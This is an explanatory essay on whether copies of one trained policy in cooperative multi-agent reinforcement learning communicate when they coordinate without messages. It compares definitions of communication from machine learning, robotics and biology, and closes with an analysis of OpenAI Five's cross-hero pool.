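# Coordination without messages among copies of one policy: does it count as communication?

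## The setting: copies of one policy that see the same game

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error to act in the same environment. In cooperative settings, the programs share one reward and very often run copies of the same trained neural network. Suppose two such copies are playing a simulated ball game, and both receive the position of a loose ball at the same instant. One runs left to fetch it and the other runs right into open space. Their runs fit together as if they had called out to each other, although neither sent a message, which raises the question of what, if anything, passed between them.

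Whether the copies' coordination counts as communication depends on what each copy received, what it remembered and how it came to behave as it does. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) gives the field's usual terms for these.

An agent receives information about the game and picks moves. Here, each player is an agent. The state is everything about the game at one moment, whether or not any agent can see it. An observation is what one agent receives at one step, an action is what it does next, and the reward is a number that scores the result for the whole team. The training algorithm uses the reward to distinguish better behaviour from worse, but the agents do not act on it while they play.

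A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent has observed to an action or to probabilities over actions. It often uses more than the latest observation. If the ball disappears behind another player, an agent with a record of the last few steps still has a good idea where the ball is. The sequence of an agent's own past observations and actions is called its history. For agent 1, with history h₁ and action a₁, the policy is written π₁(h₁) = a₁, or π₁(a₁ | h₁) if it gives probabilities. In practice, the network keeps a compressed version of the history in an internal memory.

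Copies are agents that run the same policy with the same parameters, which are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Each copy has its own inputs and memory, and this is enough to produce the scene with the ball. Suppose the field is a line marked from 0 to 10, with the ball at 5, one copy at 6 and the other at 7. Each copy receives its own position, its teammate's and the ball's, in that order, so the inputs are [6, 7, 5] and [7, 6, 5], which describe the same facts and differ only in the order of the numbers. If the policy is "if you are nearer to the ball than your teammate, run to it; otherwise run away from it and make room", the copy at 6 runs left and the copy at 7 runs right.

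The order matters a great deal, though. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) starts from the fact that a shared policy gives equal outputs for equal inputs. If the copies are at 4 and 6, the ball is at 5, and each copy receives distances to the ball instead of positions, both receive [1, 1]. A deterministic policy then sends both to the ball or neither. The simplest case of this problem is the XOR game, in which two players each pick one of two actions and earn a reward only if their picks differ. Copies with a deterministic policy and nothing to tell them apart always pick the same action, so they earn zero however long they train.

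So if two copies act differently, something they act on must differ, such as a position, an identifying number, a memory, or a random draw. This difference need not be private information, meaning something that one agent has and a teammate lacks. The copies at 6 and 7 both know all three positions and differ only in which position is their own.

### What each agent can see

Researchers classify team problems by how much of the state each agent sees. This amount strongly affects how easily the agents can coordinate without messages.

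Boutilier proposed the multi-agent Markov decision process as a general framework in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*. In this model every agent sees the full state, which makes coordination during play close to trivial. A planner can work out the best joint action for every state, as if a single player moved the whole team, and give each agent its own part of the plan. If the plan for some state is (left, right), agent 1's policy has "left" at that state and agent 2's has "right". Because both agents see the same state, they always follow the same line of the plan. The parts must come from one plan, a condition that copies of one policy meet by construction. Agents that each work out a plan for themselves may settle on different ones, and Amato notes that they need some additional coordination to avoid this.

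Suppose fog covers half the field, the same half for every agent. The agents no longer see the full state, but they all see the same part of it, so they can still coordinate through a shared plan, using their common history in place of the state. This setting is called a multi-agent partially observable Markov decision process. The definition covers both teams whose members all see the same observations and teams whose members see different things and send them to all the others at every step. This difference doesn't matter for finding the best policy, but it largely determines whether the agents communicate. In the first kind of team, the shared observation is a common cause that correlates the agents' actions without any agent affecting another. In the second, the agents all exchange messages at every step.

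In a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, each agent sees something different. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of two robots that push a box together, where any time spent on talking is time not spent on pushing. Each agent has a local policy, which maps its own history to an action. With two agents, the probability of a pair of actions is then a product:

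π(a₁, a₂ | h₁, h₂) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) · π₂(a₂ | h₂)

The product above means that once both histories are fixed, knowing one agent's choice gives you no further information about the other's. The two players' moves can still be highly correlated over a whole game, because both histories may contain the same ball.

Private information makes it harder to plan for a team. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy for two or more agents over a limited number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, showed that free communication makes the problem PSPACE-complete, the same class as the problem of one agent with a partial view. If messages are free and arrive at once and intact, each agent can send every observation to the others,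 so all of them have the same information. A team whose members already see the same things has no observations to send.

Actual games tend to fall between these models. OpenAI Five, a team of five copies of one policy that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2, is close to the model in which every player sees the same part of the state.

### How a team comes to consist of copies

Agents usually come to have the same policy through parameter sharing, in which all agents use one network during training and each agent's experience updates it. Patil and colleagues describe this as the default for teams of interchangeable agents. Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer were among those who brought it to deep networks. Their 2017 paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, covers cooperation without explicit communication, including tasks with hundreds of agents.

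A single network can produce different kinds of player if each agent's number is attached to its observation. An observation ω that all agents share then becomes (ω, 1) for agent 1 and (ω, 2) for agent 2, so no two agents can receive the same input. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that one policy can then contain an entirely different rule for each number, including the best rule for each. A goalkeeper and a striker, for example, can be copies of the same policy. Sharing a policy therefore implies rather little about whether the agents behave alike, but it does mean that each agent carries the complete rule its teammates follow, as well as its own.

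Self-play is training in which a policy plays with or against copies of itself. Terry and colleagues point out that in a purely competitive game, parameter sharing with labels amounts to the simplest form of self-play. In a team game, the copy is a partner, and training changes both players' habits in the same way at the same time. A habit that works only if both players have it can therefore take hold easily.

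Parameter sharing is one instance of a wider practice, centralised training with decentralised execution, in which training may use information that no agent will have during play. Often a critic uses this information. The critic is a second network that estimates how well the agents are doing and guides the updates to the policy. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic computes Q(s, a₁, …, a_N) from the full state s and the actions of all N agents, while each agent's action comes from π₁(a₁ | o₁), π₂(a₂ | o₂) and so on, where o₁ is agent 1's own observation. The critic is not used after training, so it affects play only through the policy parameters it helped to train.

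The label "decentralised execution" does not guarantee that agents act without receiving information from one another. Amato observes that nobody seems to have defined the practice formally, and gives the example of the Multi-Agent Transformer, a network that picks the team's actions one agent at a time. Papers often list it under decentralised execution, though it cannot run unless each agent's choice reaches the agents after it. AlphaStar, the StarCraft player, is even further from decentralised execution, since one central agent controls all the units and has no teammate to communicate with. To find out what passes between agents, one has to look at what enters each agent's network during play.

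### Two meanings of "independent"

Papers on such teams use the word "independent" freely, and it has two meanings that are easy to run together.

"Independent" can mean that each agent chooses its own action during play, from its own input. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, uses the word this way for agents that train together with access to one another's actions and afterwards "operate independently". The word can also mean that the agents learned separately, each with its own network and its own updates. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2022) uses both meanings in one paragraph. There, "independent learning" means that each agent updates its own policy, and a few lines later agents that shared a network in training "act independently" at test time.

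Copies choose their actions separately, but they did not learn separately, and the names of training methods can be misleading about this. Independent PPO sounds like a method for training a group of separate learners, but, as Amato points out, its standard implementations share parameters, so the results that made it popular came from copies. Even learners with separate networks usually run the same algorithm and update at the same time on data from the same games, so separate training is partly a matter of degree.

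If two agents from unconnected training runs coordinate perfectly the first time they meet, either the game has one obvious solution or something during play aligned their behaviour. Two copies of one policy may coordinate perfectly without anything happening during play to align them, because training could have put both halves of the behaviour into the one network. "The agents acted independently and yet in concert" sounds mysterious only if the reader takes "independently" to mean that they were trained separately.

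### What a message channel looks like

A message channel is a dedicated output of one agent that another receives as input and that has no other effect on the game. Grupen and colleagues show what it changes, using a game in which two pursuers chase a target. Without a channel, a pursuer receives at each step

[own position, teammate's position, target's position]

and with a channel it receives

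[own position, teammate's position, target's position, teammate's last message].

The teammate now produces both a movement and a message at each step. The formal difference is the message output and the one additional input it feeds.

Whether agents can send messages is separate from whether they are copies of one policy. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes teams of copies that can send each other messages. In its method of reinforced inter-agent learning, the shared network takes in an agent's current observation, the messages other agents sent one step earlier, and the agent's memory, last action, last message and index number. It uses these to rate the possible moves and messages.

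If the two copies chasing the ball had a channel, the copy at 6 would receive [6, 7, 5, m], with m from its teammate. But the teammate has seen nothing that the copy at 6 has not. If the policy is deterministic and uses no memory, the teammate's next move can also be computed by feeding [7, 6, 5] into the same network. The message could still help if the teammate had made a random choice, or if fog hid the right-hand side of the field from only one copy, because m could then carry information that the other inputs do not contain.

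It is less clear what makes m different in kind from the 7, since both are numbers in the input and the teammate's behaviour produced both. The standard answer is that they differ in their effects. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats a message as an action that does not affect the environment and that only other agents observe. Pynadath and Tambe make much the same distinction: messages change what teammates believe without directly changing the world, whereas ordinary actions change the world, as when a player runs to 7 and so is no longer at 3. They concede that the distinction is sometimes blurry in practice. The mathematics does not require it either, because, as Amato notes, adding the messages to the lists of actions and observations turns a model with messages into an ordinary Dec-POMDP.

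One can therefore check mechanically whether a team that someone else has built has a message channel, by going through the inputs each agent receives during play and looking for one that comes only from another agent's output and has no other effect in the game. If there is none, the agents have no message channel. Their inputs still include the teammate's position, though, which can be informative. Amato and *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both call information that travels this way implicit communication, a term that assumes it counts as communication.

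## Choosing a definition of communication

Whether a copy communicates when its teammate reads its position depends on the definition of communication, and researchers who study teams of agents disagree on the definition. Three versions of the ball game show how their definitions differ.

The same-ball case is the original one, and its policy is deterministic. The ball is at 5, the copy at 6 fetches it, and the copy at 7 runs right to make room.

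In the hidden-opponent case, fog hides the right-hand end of the field only from the copy at 6. The copy at 7 sees an opponent at 9 and stays where it is. The copy at 6 cannot see the opponent, but it sees that the copy at 7 has not run, and it kicks the ball left instead of right.

In the ignored-channel case, the copies can also send each other numbers. The copy at 7 sends 1 when it sees an opponent and 0 when it doesn't, but the copy at 6 picks the same action whichever number arrives.

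### Definitions built on messages

The working convention in multi-agent reinforcement learning is that agents communicate through a message channel. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) uses a model that splits each agent's actions into game moves and messages, with no overlap. The convention is practical because an experimenter can compare the team's scores with and without the channel and record every message.

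Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, follow the same convention. They note, however, that if a message is a list of continuous numbers and training sends error signals back through it, the channel is equivalent to one more layer in a larger network that contains both agents. In their view, such a system is multi-agent only if the channel carries discrete symbols. Having a channel therefore does not guarantee that there are two separate parties. Copies without a channel avoid this problem, because nothing that one copy computes internally reaches the other.

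The scheme of sender, message and receiver goes back to the signalling games of the philosopher David Lewis, which Brian Skyrms later developed. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, trace to Lewis a game in which a speaker describes an object and a listener has to pick it out from several. The smallest version has two states of the world, two signals and two acts. The sender sees the state and picks a signal, the receiver sees only the signal and picks an act, and both score if the act suits the state. The signal is useful only because the receiver cannot see the state. Each player has four deterministic rules, which makes 16 pairs, and exactly two pairs always score. One uses signal A for the first state and B for the second, and the other does the reverse. These two pairs work equally well, so the players need a convention to settle on one.

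Lazaridou and Baroni describe a modern version in which the sender sees two photographs, one marked as the target, and sends a single symbol to a receiver that must identify the target. Agents learned to do this well. They did nearly as well when Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the photographs with random noise, so the symbols can hardly have been words for things like dogs and cars. Success in a signalling game therefore shows that the sender conveyed information, but not what the information was.

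A channel can also carry messages that nobody uses, which happened in the experiments of Lowe and colleagues. They therefore name two prerequisites for communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its sequence of messages over a game depends statistically on its observations or on its actions. An agent with policy π and observation o shows positive listening if there is some message m from another agent for which

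‖π(o, 0) − π(o, m)‖ > 0

where 0 is a blank message and the bars measure the distance between the courses of play that follow. They concede that both conditions are very loose, and that most agents with a channel will satisfy them to some extent. In practice, one asks how much an agent signals or listens.

Neither condition requires the message to contain anything new. Suppose the copy at 7 sends the ball's position, and the copy at 6 uses the message instead of its own view of the ball to decide where to run. This meets the conditions for both signalling and listening, yet the copies would have made the same runs without the channel.

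### The dispute over intent

Researchers who build robots to work with people often distinguish kinds of communication by intent. Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, call communication explicit when the sender deliberately tries to share specific information, as when a robot nods to answer a question. Implicit communication conveys information that is inherent in the sender's behaviour but not deliberately shared. For example, a person can tell what a robot is attending to by following its gaze.

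Their experiment suggests that implicit communication helps people work with a robot. Volunteers taught a humanoid robot called Leonardo the names of three buttons and then had it switch all of them on. For some volunteers, the robot's gaze followed their pointing and it looked confused when it failed to understand. For the others, it gave such cues only in reply to a direct question. The first group took 101 seconds on average and made about half as many errors as the second, which took 175 seconds. Each group had only nine people, and the robot's behavior differed between the groups in several ways, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from gaze.

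Grupen and colleagues object that intent is hard to apply to artificial agents, because one would have to ascribe human-like mental states to them and also give them the ability to reason about one another's mental states. Paul Grice's account of meaning, the best known in philosophy, requires even more. Smit (2016) recounts it in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*: a speaker who means something intends the hearer to form a belief, and to form it by recognising that intention. Smit also describes a rival view, on which words get their meaning from conventions for their use, without needing a mental act.

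Leonardo's gaze also raises the question of whose intent should count. The robot presumably had no goal of showing people what it was attending to, but its designers did, and they modelled its cues on human ones so that people would read them correctly. One could call the gaze implicit communication by the robot or a deliberate message from its designers. A trained policy is in a similar position, except that a training algorithm, which has no intentions either, shaped its behaviour.

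Cristiano Castelfranchi and colleagues defend a weaker requirement. In what they call behavioural implicit communication, an agent performs an ordinary practical action and relies on a teammate watching it in order to let the teammate understand something. The action itself is the message, without any special gesture or symbol. If the teammate merely happens to be watching, the agent has not communicated with it. For a trained policy, we can interpret "relies on" in terms of behaviour by asking whether a copy would act the same way if its teammate could not see it. This is easy to check if the copy's input includes whether the teammate can see it. Otherwise, we have to look at how the policy came to act as it does.

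Grupen and colleagues do not require intent. They take the idea of implicit signals from De Greef and Nolfi (2010), *Evolution of implicit and explicit communication in a group of mobile robots*. An implicit signal comes from an agent's physical position as it interacts with its environment. Teammates observe it passively, so neither side needs a channel or a theory of the other's mind. This makes the definition easy to apply, but under it the copies in the same-ball case exchange implicit signals at every step, because each copy's input contains the other's position.

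### Signals and cues in biology

Biologists have the same problem with intent, since they don't want to have to decide what a firefly means by its flash. Many of them look at evolutionary history instead. Stegmann (2013), in *A primer on information and influence in animal communication*, quotes John Maynard Smith and David Harper, who define a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response has also evolved. A cue also gives information, but it didn't evolve to do so.

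A rattlesnake's rattle provides both a signal and a cue. It probably evolved to ward off predators by advertising that the snake is venomous, which makes it a signal. But the clicks also come faster when the snake is warm, and a warm snake is more agile and more dangerous. California ground squirrels become more vigilant when they hear a warmer snake. The click rate is a cue because it did not evolve to convey the snake's temperature to squirrels.

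Scott-Phillips, in *The evolution of communication*, states the definition symmetrically. When an action causes a reaction, the test is whether natural selection designed each of them for that role. If both are designed for their roles, the action is a signal. If only the reaction is, the action is a cue, and if only the action is, it is coercion. Smit's example of coercion is a push, which moves its victim whether or not the victim has evolved to respond to pushes.

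A simulation shows why the definition requires both an action and a reaction. Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, put agents on a grid with food at random places and gave each agent a light. They measured the action as A = b × c, where b is how readily an agent uses its light and c is how closely the light tracks the presence of food. They measured the reaction as R = m × d, where m is how readily an agent moves and d is how strongly it heads for other agents' lights. Communication exists when A and R are both close to 1. In 500 runs that started with all four numbers at zero, communication never evolved, although it would have helped the agents find food. It could evolve if one of the two halves was present from the start.

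The agents in this simulation could see only the lights of agents with the same four numbers, so each sender and its receivers were in effect copies. Signalling was still hard to get started, because copies can all send signals and respond to them only once their shared rule includes both behaviours.

For trained agents, training takes the place of natural selection. In the hidden-opponent case, the copy at 7 sends a signal if training made it stay put because of the effect on its teammate and also shaped the teammate's response. If it stays put only to avoid the opponent, the teammate is responding to a cue.

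### The same words in recent papers

In the current literature, "implicit communication" refers to quite different things. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* covers signals that agents embed in their actions and traces they leave in the environment, and compares these to ant pheromones. According to the survey, such signals are ambiguous because an agent has to learn which changes in its surroundings a teammate made on purpose and which are side effects of ordinary play.

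Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination*, use the term for a method in which agents exchange messages only during training. Each agent learns to reconstruct, from its own observation, the message it would have had after the exchange. During play it works from its own observation alone. The method is meant to make coordination more robust. In a simulated traffic junction, limits on bandwidth cut the performance of agents with a channel by about 10 to 30%, and corrupted messages cut it by about 60%. An ant that follows a trail learns during the task where another ant has been, whereas these agents receive no messages during play. They are coordinating implicitly, and calling this communication invites confusion.

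Peters and colleagues define communication very broadly, as the transfer or exchange of signals that someone can interpret to form information. They include unintended signals such as bodily reactions, and cite the slogan "one cannot not communicate". But their survey leaves out the information in agents' positions, so they select papers using a much narrower definition than the one they state.

*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which studies teams of language models, defines an explicit-communication protocol through a public stream, a sequence of values that every agent observes, such as a shared chat. Each agent acts on the stream and on its own observations, actions and rewards. The stream is the only information relevant to coordination that the agents share.

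Read literally, this definition covers a shared game state, so two copies that watch the same ball would be communicating explicitly. The ball's position, recorded to a fixed number of decimals, is a publicly observed sequence with finitely many values, and the definition doesn't require an agent to have produced it.

The model around the definition is stricter than the definition itself. In the model, each value of the stream is y = G(a), where a is the combination of actions that all the agents have just taken. A ball's position does not follow such a rule, because the same actions can occur with different positions. If both copies stand still, the ball may stay at 5 or an opponent may kick it to 4. But Xie and colleagues call this form a convenience and allow the game state to have effects through an enlarged model, which weakens the objection. They also describe a constant G, under which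 the stream never changes, as no communication, yet they say their definition covers teams with no exchange.

This does no harm in their paper, where the definition brings many kinds of team into one mathematical framework. But it means that the label "explicit-communication protocol" isn't evidence that anything passed between agents.

### Too broad or too narrow

Critics of broad definitions usually complain that they count all influence as communication. Stegmann quotes two such definitions from biology. For E. O. Wilson, an organism communicates when its action alters the probabilities of another's behaviour in a way that is adaptive for either or both. For W. J. Smith, communication is "any sharing of information between entities". In a team game, nearly everything an agent does changes what its teammates see and so what they do next. On Wilson's definition, a team whose members can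 see each other communicates almost constantly, so the word can no longer be used to distinguish one team from another.

A defender could reserve the word "communication" for strong influence, measuring how much an agent's behaviour depends on a teammate's position, as Grupen and colleagues did with their pursuers. This helps, but in the same-ball case each copy's behaviour depends completely on the other's position. If the copy at 7 had started at 5.5, the copy at 6 would have run away from the ball. An agent's behaviour can therefore depend strongly on a teammate's position even when neither tells the other anything.

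Narrow definitions have the opposite fault of missing gestures and anything else that works through ordinary movement. Quinn's *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels* (2001) gives a clear example. He evolved neural networks for pairs of simulated wheeled robots that had to travel 25 centimetres together in ten seconds without colliding or losing each other. The robots had no dedicated communication channel, only infra-red sensors that had a range of about five centimetres and did not reveal which way the other robot was facing. Of 30 evolutionary runs, 27 succeeded, and every successful run ended with a population in which all the robots behaved alike, yet one robot in a pair led and the other followed.

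In the run that Quinn analysed, each robot begins by turning anticlockwise until it nearly faces its partner. If robot B finishes first, it moves very close to A and edges back and forth, which saturates one of A's sensors while A is still turning. After three time steps of this, A's network makes it reverse once it has finished its turn, and B follows. A robot whose partner has not come that close by the time it finishes turning moves forward and becomes the follower. By approaching, B therefore informs A that B has finished turning, which A's sensors could not detect directly.

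A definition that requires a channel excludes coordination without messages, even though such coordination does everything that a spoken "you lead" would do. The definition is still convenient for research on emergent language, which studies the messages themselves. It does not help someone who wants to know whether the members of a team without a channel communicate, because it makes the answer "no" regardless of how they behave.

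### Private information that changes a teammate's behaviour

For a team of copies, the most useful definition lies between these extremes: an agent communicates with a teammate when its private information changes the teammate's behaviour. Let x be the private information of agent 1, let c be everything that agent 2 receives without agent 1's help, and let a₂ be agent 2's next action. Agent 1 communicates with agent 2 if there are two values u and v for which

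P(a₂ | c, x := u) ≠ P(a₂ | c, x := v)

The sign := means setting agent 1's private information to that value and leaving the rest of the game unchanged. In the hidden-opponent case, x is whether the copy at 7 sees an opponent. The teammate kicks left if x is set to "yes" and right if it is set to "no". In the ignored-channel case, the teammate does the same thing either way. In the same-ball case, there is no private information to set.

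Setting x is different from waiting for it to vary. If the fog were thinner, both copies might see the same opponent. What the copy at 7 saw would then correlate with what its teammate did, even if neither copy could see the other, because the opponent would be a common cause. To distinguish this from communication, one would have to change one copy's information alone.

A worked example from Stegmann makes clear why watching a teammate is sometimes informative and sometimes not. A stag wants to know whether a rival is weak, and begins by thinking this 50% likely. Suppose weak stags roar frequently 5% of the time and strong stags 80% of the time. After the rival has roared frequently, the probability that it is weak is

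(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.06

The roar has lowered the probability from 50% to 6%. In the same-ball case, the policy and the three positions already determine where each copy will run, so watching a copy run does not change any probability. The stag also needs to know the two percentages to interpret the roar. A copy already has its teammate's rule in its own network, but the network does not necessarily use that rule to interpret what the teammate does.

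A random draw counts as private information too. If both copies are equally far from the ball, and one picks "run" at random and the other sees this and holds back, the first has communicated its choice. A push does not count as communication, even if the agent pushed because of something only it saw. The push changes where the teammate is, and the definition concerns what the teammate chooses, with the teammate's position held fixed as part of c.

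The definition has two drawbacks. It counts cues as communication, so the warm rattlesnake communicates its temperature to the squirrel. It also excludes the copy that sends its teammate the position of a ball they can both see, though in everyday speech a person who reads a road sign aloud to a passenger is surely communicating. Both drawbacks seem acceptable here, because the question is whether the copies needed anything to pass between them in order to coordinate.

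The table applies each definition to the three cases. For the ignored channel, the verdict concerns the messages only.

| Definition of communication | Same ball | Hidden opponent | Ignored channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a dedicated channel (convention in multi-agent reinforcement learning) | No | No | Yes |
| Signalling game (Lewis, Skyrms) | No, the receiver sees the state itself | Yes, if the move serves as the signal | No, the act ignores the signal |
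| Signalling plus listening (Lowe and colleagues) | No | Only if the move stands in for a message | No, nobody listens |
| Deliberate sharing (Breazeal and colleagues, explicit) | No | Only if the copy has the goal of informing | Only if the sender has that goal |
| Information inherent in behaviour (Breazeal and colleagues, implicit) | No, the runs convey nothing new | Yes | No |
| Behavioural implicit communication (Castelfranchi and colleagues) | No | Only if the copy relies on being watched | No |
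| Implicit signals from position (De Greef and Nolfi; Grupen and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signals in actions or traces (*Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*) | No | Yes, if the teammate has learned to read the move | No |
| Messages exchanged only in training (Lee and colleagues) | Only if training included them | Only if training included them | No |
| Evolved signal (Maynard Smith and Harper; Scott-Phillips), with training in place of evolution | No | Signal or cue, depending on training | No, there is no response |
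| Any adaptive influence (Wilson) | Yes, once the copies react to each other's moves | Yes | No |
| Any sharing or transfer of information (Smith; Peters and colleagues) | Yes, if a visible position counts | Yes | Arguably, since someone could interpret the messages |
| Public stream (Xie and colleagues), read literally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private information changes a teammate's behaviour | No | Yes | No |

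The definitions disagree most about the hidden opponent case, where several of them depend on facts about the copy's goals or training that nobody could learn from watching the game. The definition in the last row doesn't depend on such facts. It agrees with Breazeal and colleagues' definition of implicit communication in all three cases, but replaces "information inherent in behaviour" with something an experimenter can vary.

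### What a signalling function would add

Some readers will want a stricter definition of communication. They may feel that if the copy at 7 was only avoiding an opponent, it told its teammate nothing, even if the teammate found the action useful. They require the action to have a signalling function, meaning that training shaped it at least partly because of its effect on teammates.

If the copy at 7 would stay put in front of an opponent even when alone on the field, its behaviour is a cue. If instead it stops two steps earlier than it needs to, and training favoured the early stop because it gave teammates time to kick the other way, the early stop has a signalling function. The teammate may behave identically in both cases, so an experiment on the teammate can't distinguish the two cases. That requires evidence about training, such as saved versions of the policy from different stages,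 or a second policy trained in a game where teammates could not see each other.

The difference could matter to someone who wants a team to stop passing information, because a cue would be much harder to train away than a signal. If teammates stopped watching, the early stop would have only disadvantages, and further training would probably remove it. The ordinary stop would remain, because it is useful even when no one is watching.

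A cue can also turn into a signal. In Quinn's simulation, the robots first evolved to drive straight ahead, and then to avoid collisions. Two robots that met head-on got stuck, each alternately moving forward and backing off, until some of them evolved to reverse when a partner stayed close for long. The leader's response to the follower's approach began as this reversal. *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* describes a similar path in simulated agents that learned about food from nestmates. When an agent returned to the nest, and how long it stayed, were at first by-products of its movements. Other agents came to react to them, and selection then turned them into reliable signals of where the food was.

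The change is gradual, so there may be no single point at which the function appears. Training on a team reward makes such a point even harder to find, because the algorithm reinforces an action that led to a good result whether the benefit came from the action itself or from a teammate's response to it. For example, both kinds of benefit can shape how an agent stops in front of an opponent.

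## Listing what the agents share: the case of OpenAI Five

If communication means that one agent's private information changes a teammate's behaviour, we first need to know what private information each agent has and how it could reach the others. For a team of copies, six questions cover most of this.

1. What does each agent observe? Inputs that all agents receive are a common cause of their actions, while inputs that differ may be private information.
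2. What memory does each agent keep? Two agents with the same inputs now may remember different things.
3. Do the agents share random draws? A draw that only one agent has is private, and a draw that all of them can read lets them coordinate without informing each other.
4. Do values computed inside one agent's network enter another's?
5. What does each agent see of its teammates' past actions?
6. How do the agents share the reward? This affects what training teaches them to do for each other.

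The best source for what the agents share is the code or a detailed diagram of the network, because a short description can easily omit the parts that matter. OpenAI Five is a good example.

### What the five copies observe

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Fog hides everything that is not near a team's own units and buildings, but teammates share vision, so all five can see the same parts of the map.

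*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the final version of OpenAI Five. Five copies of one network with about 159 million parameters control the five heroes, one each. Each copy receives about 16,000 values as input, 7.5 times a second. These values include the position, health and speed of up to 189 units, including heroes, buildings and the small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps. Nearly all the values are the same for all five copies. A further input identifies the hero each copy controls, so that the copies can choose different actions.

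A few other inputs differ between copies:

- a map of the copy's immediate surroundings, 8 squares by 8, with the terrain, the creeps and any spells that cover an area of ground
- the copy's own previous action
- the distance and direction from the copy's hero to every unit, whether the two are attacking each other, and when the unit's projectile will arrive
- the number of creeps and heroes in the line between the copy's hero and each other hero.

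Much of this is only technically private. Every copy receives the positions of all visible units, so it can work out an enemy's distance from a teammate by subtraction. It also receives a grid for each teammate showing which nearby ground is passable.

Two of the inputs, the local map and the previous action, are harder for other copies to recover. The published list of inputs includes spells that cover an area only as part of the local map, so a copy may have no input showing that a teammate is standing next to one. The previous action records what a copy chose, including the target, even before it has a visible effect.

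### Memory and random draws

Each copy has its own long short-term memory, or LSTM, a layer whose internal state carries over from one step to the next. The five memories start from the same parameters and receive nearly the same inputs, but each copy has information about which hero it controls, so the memories can diverge.

Berner and colleagues found traces of plans in these memories. They trained small networks to predict, from each copy's LSTM, whether its hero would soon help to destroy a given enemy building, without letting the predictions affect how the copies learned to play. In one game, the heroes Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden attacked a tower and the predictions for both rose, then fell back to zero when enemy heroes chased the two heroes away. In a question-and-answer session that the OpenAI team member nadipity opened on Reddit in April 2019, a colleague estimated that the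 copies commit to particular towers and objectives 60 to 90 seconds ahead.

Since the copies have the same parameters and nearly the same inputs, Gyrocopter's teammates could in principle work out most of its plan. But the software draws each action at random from the policy's probabilities, and Berner and colleagues describe no random value that the copies share for this purpose, so the teammates can't know the result of a draw until something reveals it.

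The copies did share some random values. At the start of each training game, the software randomly assigned each hero to some of the three lanes, the main paths between the bases, and penalised heroes that left their lanes. All five copies received all five assignments. Shared random assignments can spread a team across the map without any copy informing another, although Berner and colleagues found that the lane assignments gave little benefit.

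### The cross-hero pool

Announcing the team on 25 June 2018, OpenAI (2018) wrote that the heroes' networks had no "explicit communication channel" between them. The World Economic Forum's *These five algorithms worked together to beat humans at a video game* (2018) went further and reported that none of the algorithms could communicate with one another. That doesn't follow from the lack of an explicit channel, because agents that can see each other might communicate through what they do. In the final version, values do pass directly between the networks, through an operation that Berner and colleagues call a cross-hero pool.

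1. Each copy condenses its inputs into one long vector, and the software appends a description of the hero that the copy controls.
2. A layer of the network mixes all of this into a new vector v.
3. For each position k in the first quarter of v, the software takes the largest of the five copies' values, mₖ = max(vₖ⁽¹⁾, …, vₖ⁽⁵⁾), and gives it to all five copies.
4. Each copy joins these shared values to the other three quarters of its own vector and passes the result to its LSTM, which determines the action.

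Suppose training has produced a position in v that is 1 when a dangerous spell covers the ground near the copy's own hero and 0 otherwise. If only the third hero is near such a spell, the five copies compute 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. Every copy then receives the maximum, which is 1. The other four now have the information that a spell threatens a hero on the team, but not which one.

The network could also convey which hero a signal concerns. Because it has information about which hero it controls when it computes v, it could use five positions, one for each hero, and leave a position at 0 unless it controls the matching hero. The third copy then computes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the others compute only zeros. The maximum at each position gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), so all five copies receive exactly what the third copy computed. With hundreds of positions available, the pool could carry a detailed account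 of information that only one copy has in its inputs.

The pool could not carry a copy's memory directly, because it comes before the LSTM. If Gyrocopter's copy has a plan only in its memory, the plan has to influence an action first. That action enters the copy's inputs at the next step as its previous action, and the pool can pass it to the other four. This could tell them where Gyrocopter is heading before it has visibly moved, or the result of a random draw.

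The pooled quarter of the vector fits the definition of a message channel given earlier, because one copy computes its values, the others receive them, and they have no other effect on the game. One could object that the copies don't choose these values as they choose an action, and that the values are just part of the network's internal processing. Lazaridou and Baroni raised this problem about continuous messages. If training sends error signals back through the maximum, one might as well describe OpenAI Five as a single network with five memories and five sets of actions. But that description also doesn't support the claim that five separate agents coordinated without a channel.

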